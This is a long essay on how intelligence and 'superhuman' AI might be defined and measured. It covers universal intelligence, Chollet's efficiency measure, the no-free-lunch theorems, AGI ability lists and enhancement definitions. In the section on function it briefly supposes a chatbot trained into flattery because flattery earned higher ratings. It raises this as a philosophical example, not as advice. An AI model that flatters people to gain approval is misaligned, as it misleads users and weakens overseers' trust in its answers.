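Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment of complexity 2 has a weight of 1/4 and one of complexity 4 has a weight of 1/16. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

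Some environments must count more than others, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

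The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to reward would outrank it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

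Legg and Hutter didn't know how high people would score on their measure of intelligence. They thought that human brains might be so specialised for handling information from human senses that some learning programs would score higher than people. A machine could therefore be superhuman on this measure without being very useful.

The formula seems to spare a builder from listing cognitive functions. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground earns a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, nothing for climbing it, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will mostly stay at the bottom, so its inability to plan lowers its score even though the formula has no term for planning.

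Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. A practical test would have to try the agent in a sample of environments and estimate the total. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their stated reason was that people trying to build generally intelligent machines will have no reliable way to measure progress until researchers define intelligence more precisely.

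### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter had to assume a particular "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. For most purposes the choice hardly matters, because any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes a complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of only two bits makes a weight four times larger or smaller.

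Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 2 and 4, respectively, and on another these values are reversed.

| Complexities | Weights | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1/4 and 1/16 | 0.2375 | 0.125 |
| 4 and 2 | 1/16 and 1/4 | 0.10625 | 0.21875 |

A scores about twice as high as B on the first machine and about half as high on the second, though neither agent has changed. This example takes only two environments from an infinite sum, and the rest of the sum could cancel the effect.

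Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on the full sum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent acts as the favoured agent would, but gives no further reward after the first departure. The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short description, which gives it most of the weight.

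The same trick can also make AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent, score almost nothing. This happens if 99.9% of the weight goes to an environment that punishes an agent forever for making AIXI's first move and fully rewards any other. A new reference machine can assign this weight while needing only about ten extra bits to run any program written for the old one, because each extra bit halves a weight and ten halvings reduce it to about a thousandth. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

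Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. That may be true, and the machines in the proofs are certainly contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, based on how easily machines can imitate each other, which failed because the probability distribution it needed does not exist. Requiring the reference machine to resemble an ordinary one would still leave researchers to choose which machine counts as ordinary. They could settle on one by convention, which would make the ranking definite, but it would then depend partly on that convention as well as on the agents.

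Another complaint is that complex environments get almost no weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that environments with a complexity of more than 100 bits hardly affect an agent's score, even though nearly all environments are that complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, far too few to describe a hospital.

"Better than human in general" is not a well-defined aim when the minds being compared have different strengths, as A and B do. But if one mind is ahead in every environment that anyone in the dispute cares about, it can be called better in general even if they disagree about the weights. For example, if A had earned 0.9 and 0.8, and B 0.3 and 0.2, A would have won on either machine. Today's AI systems don't meet this condition, since they still trail human experts on some tasks.

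### Why no mind is better at everything

The qualification "that anyone cares about" is necessary because no mind can outperform all others in every possible environment. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent, however foolish, and any rival that behaves differently, some environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival. For example, an environment could give full reward forever to any agent that continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58.

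The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make a similar point about averages. Suppose a program has seen the answers to three yes-or-no questions, all of them yes, and has to predict the fourth. If every possible set of answers is equally likely, the fourth answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so a program that predicts yes does exactly as well as one that predicts no. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, every learner gets 50% of unseen yes-or-no examples right. According to another version, every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly.

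These theorems are correct, but they are weak evidence against general intelligence because they assume that every set of answers is equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that nearly all such sets are patternless noise. At most about one random sequence in half a million can be shortened by even 20 bits, whereas real data can usually be compressed a great deal. They also found that networks designed for images learned the correct labels for tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays more easily than random labels. Problems that seem very different share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them.

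In a related reply, Legg and Hutter said that the theorems don't apply to Υ because it doesn't weight environments equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls equal weighting "absurd" for any real situation.

The theorems do not rule out a machine that is better than people at everything people do, but they show that a learner needs some assumptions about the world to learn anything. A builder who considers only realistic environments must still decide how much each should count. For example, a hospital and a chess club are both realistic environments, and a machine could be superhuman in one but hopeless in the other.

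### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that any measure depends on a choice of tasks, and calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for universal intelligence. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so we could extract a general factor of fitness from their results, but the fittest person alive couldn't survive on Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest.

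Chollet also thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. After OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes:

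value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution goes beyond the simplest program that handles the training examples. Priors measure how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience measures how much relevant new information it received in training. Chollet divides both by the length of the shortest good solution. He averages over possible courses of training, and then over tasks.

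Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both begin with priors of 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3, or 2, for the first and 0.6/0.6, or 1, for the second. The first system is twice as intelligent on this task, though an examiner who tested only the final skill would rate them equal.

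The remaining term, value, is the importance that people attach to being good at the task. Chollet calls it the "subjective frame of reference" of his definition. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the definition still depends on a choice, but a choice of values is easier to see and argue about than a choice of reference machine. Chollet's terms also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. For practical comparisons, he recommends testing systems on the same tasks, at the same level of skill and with similar prior knowledge. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level.

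A machine could be more intelligent than people on this definition, since Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the limit. But a builder may want a different kind of superiority. The Claude model that proved Valiant's conjecture had presumably learned from far more text than any mathematician could read in a lifetime, so it might rank below a bright student for efficiency, even though no student had managed the proof. A university choosing whom to teach should probably care about efficiency, but someone who just wants the proof should not.

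Legg and Hutter had earlier rejected efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. They wrote that we would not call a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But their example is about efficient use of hardware, while Chollet is mainly concerned with efficient use of information. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, takes the sensible middle position that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably covers more.

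### Superhuman at what matters

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) takes the point about human specialisation further. It argues that people are not general at all and only seem so to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. It describes Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, as good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that would beat him easily.

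They would give up on artificial general intelligence and aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. This measure is appealing because builders would no longer need an ever-growing checklist of things the machine can already do.

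But they would still need to decide which tasks to time. Suppose one machine can learn to design drugs in a week but needs ten years to learn to comfort a frightened child, while another needs a year for each. Which is more adaptable depends on how much the two tasks matter. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined usefulness or importance. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates, and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. That separation is hard to accept, because two builders with different ideas of importance could both follow the definition and rank the same machines in opposite orders.

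The proposal is also unclear about how much it requires. Its opening summary refers to exceeding people at anything *important* they can do, but its formal definition covers any task they can do. A machine that could never learn to tell a good joke would fail the formal definition but might still meet the standard in the summary.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a machine able to do anything computable is not feasible. They say that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but learning to read helps with both law and cookery. They also say that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence against this, since engineers have replaced many specialised programs with networks that handle several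 kinds of data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that large models often achieve their breadth by sending each input to specialised parts. If that works, though, one machine can contain specialists for both proteins and laundry.

In December 2025, before the paper appeared, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence, because they have limited time, memory and attention and can therefore handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems.

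Both arguments go too far. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program by hand, but this is little evidence of how well that person thinks. The infinitesimal fraction is no more informative, because most of the problems that people can't handle are the same patternless noise that weakens the no-free-lunch argument. A builder needs to know how quickly people and machines learn to solve problems that somebody wants solved.

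There may be less disagreement on that point than the exchange suggests. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun was saying in May 2026 that real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience. Both wanted machines that learn better, but their remarks don't settle who should decide what is worth learning.

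### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Economic value is a convenient measure of intelligence because it can be expressed in money. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks it leaves out most of what makes human intelligence worth having. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes challenging the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asked how a system with no empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

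Vallor argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. We call Superman superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, and can also fly. If outperforming people at a task were enough, superhuman machines would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. Bengio's requirement that a machine outperform people at a "vast array" of tasks excludes Colossus, but Vallor replies that it does so only by treating a human being as an especially versatile machine for completing tasks, which doesn't describe a parent playing with a child, who isn't looking for the most efficient solution to anything.

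Bengio first responded by asking Vallor whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. This didn't address her question, because she could grant that brains compute and still hold that there is more to human intelligence than finishing tasks. She says Bengio later returned to her question in a more conciliatory way.

Legg and Hutter had already given a better defense of using such words for performance alone. They said that consciousness, emotion and similar qualities matter to their measure only if they affect how well an agent does in some environment. They added that this doesn't mean these qualities don't exist. Similarly, someone who calls a chess program superhuman is making no claim about love or grief.

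This answer works as long as the speaker names the task. Vallor's objection is stronger when speakers stop naming it, and "superhuman at chess and coding" becomes "superhuman AI" and then "a mind better than ours". Even Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, doesn't specify whose interest counts. Machines can do far more now than when Vallor questioned Bengio, but a longer list of tasks would not answer her objection.

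A measure of performance is also limited in what it can detect. If empathy makes a nurse better at calming patients, it will raise the nurse's score. But a machine that imitated empathy perfectly would get the same score, and a patient might still care about the difference.

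## What cognitive functions are and whether there is an agreed list

Whether imitated empathy performs the same function as a nurse's real empathy depends on what a function is. Philosophers have two main accounts of function, which mostly agree about hearts and kidneys but differ on brain implants and neural networks.

### What a part does and what it is for

On one account, from Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975), a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system we want to explain. If we want to explain how the body delivers oxygen, the heart's function is to pump blood. If we want to explain how a doctor can detect a faulty valve with a stethoscope, making a thumping noise is also a function of the heart.

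Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, writing in the 1980s and 1990s, instead defined a part's function historically, as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump rather than to make noise, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the noise played no part in that. A heart that has stopped pumping is malfunctioning because pumping is still its function. Malfunction is harder to explain on Cummins's account, under which a heart that contributes nothing to circulation seems to have no circulatory function.

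The historical account has trouble with novelty. Suppose a surgeon implants a device that lets a hiker feel which way is north. For Cummins, the device has a function as soon as it helps the hiker find the way. But nobody's ancestors had such a device, so natural selection can't have given it a function. Millikan answered that new things can get their functions from whatever produced them. A chameleon may produce a pattern that no chameleon has had before, but its function is still to match the background, because selection favoured the mechanism that makes such patterns. Similarly, the implant can get its function from the engineers, who meant it to indicate north.

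The functions of a trained neural network's parts are harder to identify, because engineers didn't design most of them for a particular purpose. The philosopher Justin Garson has extended the historical account to structures that survive within a single brain because of what they do, such as connections that outcompete others during learning. A similar argument might cover training, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its error. But if flattery earned a chatbot higher ratings during training, then by this argument producing flattery would be the function of the parts that do it.

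That makes history a poor guide for improving a mind. Natural selection favoured brains that left descendants, and one result was a craving for sugar. A builder would do better to follow Cummins, choose a capacity such as proving theorems, and work out what each part contributes to it. But Cummins's account doesn't determine which capacity to choose, and neither his account nor the historical one provides a list of the functions a mind has.

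### Abilities from test scores

The longest-running attempt to list cognitive functions began with test scores. Psychologists give many people many tests, then use factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that would explain why some scores are correlated. Suppose three tests depend partly on one ability, and the strengths of that dependence, called "loadings", are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. If vocabulary and spelling correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings, the analyst adds a narrower ability that only those two depend on.

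Raymond Cattell used such results to separate fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge. His student John Horn added more broad abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities in three levels, with many narrow ones at the bottom, about eight broad ones in the middle and a single general factor at the top. Psychologists later merged these schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most empirically validated model of human cognition, and it has influenced almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to people one at a time. It is the nearest thing psychology has to an agreed list, although Horn never accepted the general factor that Carroll included.

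Statistics alone could not have settled their argument, because different sets of factors can fit the same correlations equally well. Analysts also have to judge which set makes psychological sense. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. If each test draws on a large random sample of many small, unrelated processes, any two tests will share some of them, and all the scores will correlate.

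Factor analysis also finds only the ways people differ, so it can miss parts of the mind that everyone shares. A factor analysis of petrol cars might show that price, acceleration and top speed go together, but it would find no factor for spark plugs, because every petrol car has them. Similarly, nearly all adults know that a cup still exists after someone puts a box over it, so a factor analysis of adults would find no factor for this ability. A machine could lack it and still do well on tests designed to measure differences between adults.

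A builder also can't assume that abilities that are correlated across people will change together in one person. People with better working memory tend to reason better, but in the 87 training studies, practice that improved working memory barely improved reasoning.

### Functions in the brain

Neuroscientists can't get a list of cognitive functions by going through the brain's regions, because regions and functions don't match one to one. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack used a database of brain-imaging experiments to test how well activity in Broca's area, which doctors have associated with speech since the nineteenth century, indicates that a task involves language. The area was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of those that did not. Someone who initially thought a task was 50% likely to involve language should therefore raise that probability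 to only about 69% after seeing activity in Broca's area. A single function, such as reading, also involves many regions.

Poldrack later suggested that the problem might lie as much in the list of functions as in the map. He imagined scientists in the 1860s using brain scanners to look for the mental "powers" described by Scottish philosophers such as Thomas Reid. They would almost certainly have found regions that became active when people used those powers, and taken this as evidence that the powers were real. Each region may have a single function that psychologists haven't yet named.

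He and his colleagues later built the Cognitive Atlas, a public database that links mental concepts to the tasks researchers use to measure them. In 2019, Ian Eisenberg, Poldrack and others gave more than 500 people a large set of tasks and questionnaires that psychologists use to measure self-control. Scores on the tasks correlated only weakly with answers to the questionnaires. A product sold as improving self-control could therefore improve results on one kind of measure but not the other.

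### Two lists for machines

AI researchers have drawn on this work to make their own lists. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score an AI system on ten broad abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth 10% of the total. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

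| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

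These scores are out of date because models have improved a good deal since, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave no later ones. The research group Epoch AI rated GPT-5 at 150 on its index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162, but nobody can convert that index into a score for the ten abilities. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra meant AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

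Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took the score of 57% to suggest that AI was halfway to AGI. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. "Halfway" reasonably describes the total score. Using it to measure the remaining work assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, but GPT-5 gained seven points for reasoning and none for storing long-term memories.

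*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The proposal recommends giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then plotting what percentage of the people each system outperforms on each faculty. It includes no scores for real systems.

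| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three of the ten abilities | One faculty |
| Mathematics | One of the ten | No faculty of its own |
| Speed | One of the ten | Outside the list, but worth measuring |
| Metacognition | No separate entry | One faculty |
| Social skills | Spread over several abilities | One composite faculty |
| Physical movement | Excluded | Part of generation |
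| Human standard | A well-educated adult, as the grader judges it | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school |
| Result | A total and a profile | A profile |

The same machine's memory could be rated differently depending on the list used. Suppose an assistant can't learn from its conversations, but keeps a transcript of them all and rereads it before each reply. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength hides a weakness, and they would still mark the assistant down for long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues think machines may not share the human brain's division between short-term and long-term memory. They assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time, so the assistant might do well.

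This follows from their policy of describing what a system accomplishes, not how, which matches Marr's top level of analysis. They depart from this policy when they say that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning, because whether a system matched patterns or reasoned depends on how it reached the answer.

How a list treats metacognition matters more to anyone who wants to build a level above the human mind, because Minsky's B-brain and the wise machines of Johnson and colleagues consist largely of metacognition. If a builder greatly improved a machine's ability to monitor its own thinking, the first list's total would change only if the improvement helped with something else, such as avoiding false memories. The second list would include the improvement directly, if there were a good test for it. Burnell and colleagues say existing benchmarks have large gaps in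 metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Both groups acknowledge limits to their work. Hendrycks and colleagues omit bodily skills, use examples specific to English and sample only part of general knowledge. They accept that other weights would be reasonable and warn that a total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Burnell and colleagues leave out a system's propensities, such as how readily it takes risks, don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, and give no detailed account of touch or smell. They say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

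They also say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the people in the sample, which is easy to misread. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms may differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the figure would be higher, but most people would still fail this test, even though it seems to describe an average person.

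### Whether human categories fit machines

Researchers can test whether these categories suit machines by running a factor analysis on the machines' own scores. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests. They found a general factor, as in people, but knowledge merged with reading and writing into a single factor, whereas the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model separates them. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and others had analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The studies used different models and tests, so they don't show how many abilities language models have, but neither fully reproduced the human list.

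The general factor may also arise because using more computing in training improves many separate abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, including Ilić and Gignac's, which found that many AI capabilities rise with the amount of computing used in training. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age. Public collections of models also contain many adjusted copies of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

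Another difficulty is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% right when it was an unlikely one. A person who applied the rule letter by letter would do about equally well on both. So the test partly measured GPT-4's familiarity with the wording, which a psychologist who had tried the test only on people would have had no reason to suspect. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same kind of mistake is possible with any new one.

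A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score would be a misleading measure of Astra's reasoning alone, because much of the shortfall came from working without its earlier reasoning.

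Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, report that a review of 445 language-model benchmarks found reasoning in 18.5% of the phenomena tested. Their own survey of 15,934 research papers shows a similar concentration. About 22% of the papers dealt directly with word and sentence meaning and 21% with reasoning, while six of the 14 areas on their list each appeared in fewer than 2%. A machine could be weak in those six areas without many researchers noticing.

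Their list, published in July 2026, divides the 14 areas into 91 smaller skills and groups the areas into three layers. Perception, attention and memory form the bottom layer. The middle layer has reasoning, emotion, understanding other people's minds and two kinds of language ability. The top layer includes metacognition, planning, creativity and moral reasoning. Fang and colleagues put an area higher if it develops later in people or builds on the areas below it. Judging whether someone did wrong, for example, often requires working out what that person believed and intended.

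Fang and colleagues stress that they are borrowing human categories to describe behaviour, and do not assume that a language model has a human architecture. In their instructions, they warn annotators about engineering terms such as "attention", which in machine learning names a calculation inside the network. The layers may still not suit machines. Fang and colleagues point out that language models can do well at advanced reasoning while failing at elementary tasks such as counting, which suggests that the higher layers may not depend on the lower ones at all. They acknowledge that they have not independently validated the relations between layers.

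Researchers could, in principle, test those relations, for example by improving a model's memory and seeing whether its grasp of long conversations also improved. The survey of papers can't show whether two abilities depend on each other in a model. It found that understanding other minds and social reasoning appeared in the same papers about 31 times as often as chance would predict, but this only shows that researchers tend to study them together.

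### Disagreement about cognition itself

Some philosophers want a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that every case of cognition meets and nothing else does. They hope to use it to decide whether plants and bacteria have cognition, which research programmes to pursue and which disciplines should take part. Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently supply such a mark.

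Cognitive science, on his account, has split into rival traditions, which variously define cognition as the manipulation of symbols, the activity of networks, a self-organising exchange between brain, body and surroundings, or a form of prediction. Experiments can't easily decide between these definitions, because the rivals disagree about which findings concern cognition. A brain state that one researcher takes to represent the world may be described by another as a link in a chain of causes. Even within one tradition, two groups that both treat the mind as a system for predicting its own sensations have defined cognition very differently. One definition applies to all or almost all living things, and the other only to those capable of fairly sophisticated inference about what might happen.

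Waiting for one tradition to prevail might work, but Facchin sees little reason to expect it. He also points out that if cognitive science can eventually resolve its disagreements without a definition, it doesn't urgently need one.

Facchin compares the situation to biology, where research continues without an agreed definition of life. He does not conclude that cognition has no definition or that research on it should stop. He leaves room for looser definitions, such as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together. These would leave some cases undecided, such as whether a plant has cognition, but that matters little to an engineer who wants to improve someone's memory.

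His argument is therefore strong against anyone who would require builders to wait for a definition of cognition as a whole, since that definition might never come. It is weaker against the demand to define a particular function, although psychologists disagree about some of those too. Many think that perception works by inference, while others think this is a basic mistake, so they would disagree about what an improved visual system should do. Both groups could still agree that it should let a driver see a cyclist sooner.

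### Copying porcelain and copying a computer

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that engineers who don't know what the mind's functions are should not expect to discover them by taking the mind apart, as they might a competitor's product. They argue that this plan confuses two kinds of reverse engineering, neither of which suits a mind.

Their example of the first kind is porcelain. European potters spent centuries trying to reproduce the Chinese material, using glass, soapstone and animal bones. They could judge a sample by properties such as whiteness and translucency, and the more properties matched, the more confident they could be. Their example of the second kind is copying a computer. In the late 1960s, engineers in the Soviet bloc set out to clone IBM's System/360, and by 1971 they had a machine that could run its software. Some models had quite different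 internal designs. Only the function had to match, so similar parts did not show that a copy was successful.

Guest and colleagues accuse many cognitive scientists of switching between the two. These scientists say that the mind is a kind of computer, which implies that very different machines could perform the same function. But they then support their models by pointing to correlations with brain activity, much as someone might judge a copy of a pot by the whiteness of its glaze. Guest and colleagues add that both historical projects had help. A Jesuit missionary sent home descriptions of how Chinese potters worked, and the Soviet engineers had IBM documents. Cognitive scientists can't get this kind of help because nobody designed the mind, so there are no plans for it.

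The criticism of correlations is partly right. Two systems can agree on every test in a set yet work differently, and they may differ on the next test. A high score on a human test of working memory therefore does not show that a machine has anything like it. But Guest and colleagues go too far when they treat physical measurements as irrelevant to a mind that computes. Security researchers have recovered secret keys from computer chips by measuring fluctuations in their power consumption. These measurements can reveal which calculation a chip is performing, even though another chip could do the same calculation with different fluctuations. Guest and colleagues could fairly reply that those researchers usually know which algorithm the chip runs, whereas neuroscientists have to guess.

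The objection that only engineered things can be reverse engineered seems to be mainly about the term "reverse engineering". Guest and colleagues do not object to scientists forming a theory of some mental capacity and building a model to test it.

### What a provisional list can do

In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier published a table of 33 simple substances, meaning substances that chemists had not yet managed to break down. He expected that some of them would later be broken down. The table included oxygen and sulphur, but also light, caloric (a supposed heat fluid) and lime, which turned out to be a compound. The list was still useful because chemists could use it to decide what to try to break down next.

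Lists of cognitive abilities could be useful in the same way. Burnell and colleagues call theirs a starting point and are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit it. Experiments on enhancement could help correct these lists. If a drug improved one kind of attention but not another, that would be a reason to list the two separately. If every method of improving planning improved inhibition by the same amount, the two might be one ability. The comparison with chemistry is too favorable, though, because psychologists still argue about whether a given task measures attention, whereas chemists could usually agree when they had broken a substance down.

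Anyone who defends a list of cognitive functions as provisional concedes that work on superhuman minds can begin before there is a settled account of cognition. With such a list, builders can say that a machine did better than a particular group of people on particular tests of ten abilities, but they can't infer that it has a better mind, because the list may omit something important or count one ability twice.

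The scales for both lists also stop at about the point where a superhuman project begins. On the first, a machine scores 100% whether it matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult or far exceeds one. On the second, a machine that beats everyone in the sample gets the same percentile whether its margin is narrow or huge. Abilities that no human has, such as sensing distance with lasers, have no human scores for comparison. TsviBT's target of seven standard deviations above the mean would be above the top of both scales.

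## What makes a change an improvement

A higher score on a cognitive profile shows that something has increased, but not that the increase was worth having. Shook and colleagues wanted people to say whether they were judging by physiology, normality or ethics. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions of enhancement, and four of these classify some ordinary cases differently.

### Going beyond health

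Most of the ethical literature defines an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves people's form or functioning "beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) traces this definition to the bioethicists Erik Parens and Eric Juengst.

On this view no drug or operation is an enhancement in itself. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The distinction gives an insurer or health service that can't pay for everything a reason to pay for the injured cyclist first.

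Vaccines are the usual counterexample. A vaccine makes a healthy person better at resisting a disease than people normally are, but hardly anyone thinks doctors exceed their role by giving one. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) discusses another well-known case, in which two boys are equally short, one because of a hormonal disorder and the other because of his genes. Growth hormone would be a treatment for the first boy and an enhancement for the second, although both suffer the same bullying.

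The definition, like Bostrom and Sandberg's definition of cognitive enhancement, separates enhancement from treatment without defining improvement. For someone trying to build a better mind, this is a more basic fault.

### More of a capacity

A second definition counts an intervention as an enhancement if it increases a function's ability to do what it normally does. Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, call this the "functional-augmentative" approach and think it dominates the debate. Its advantage is that people who disagree about how to live can still agree that a function has increased, for example that someone now remembers more names.

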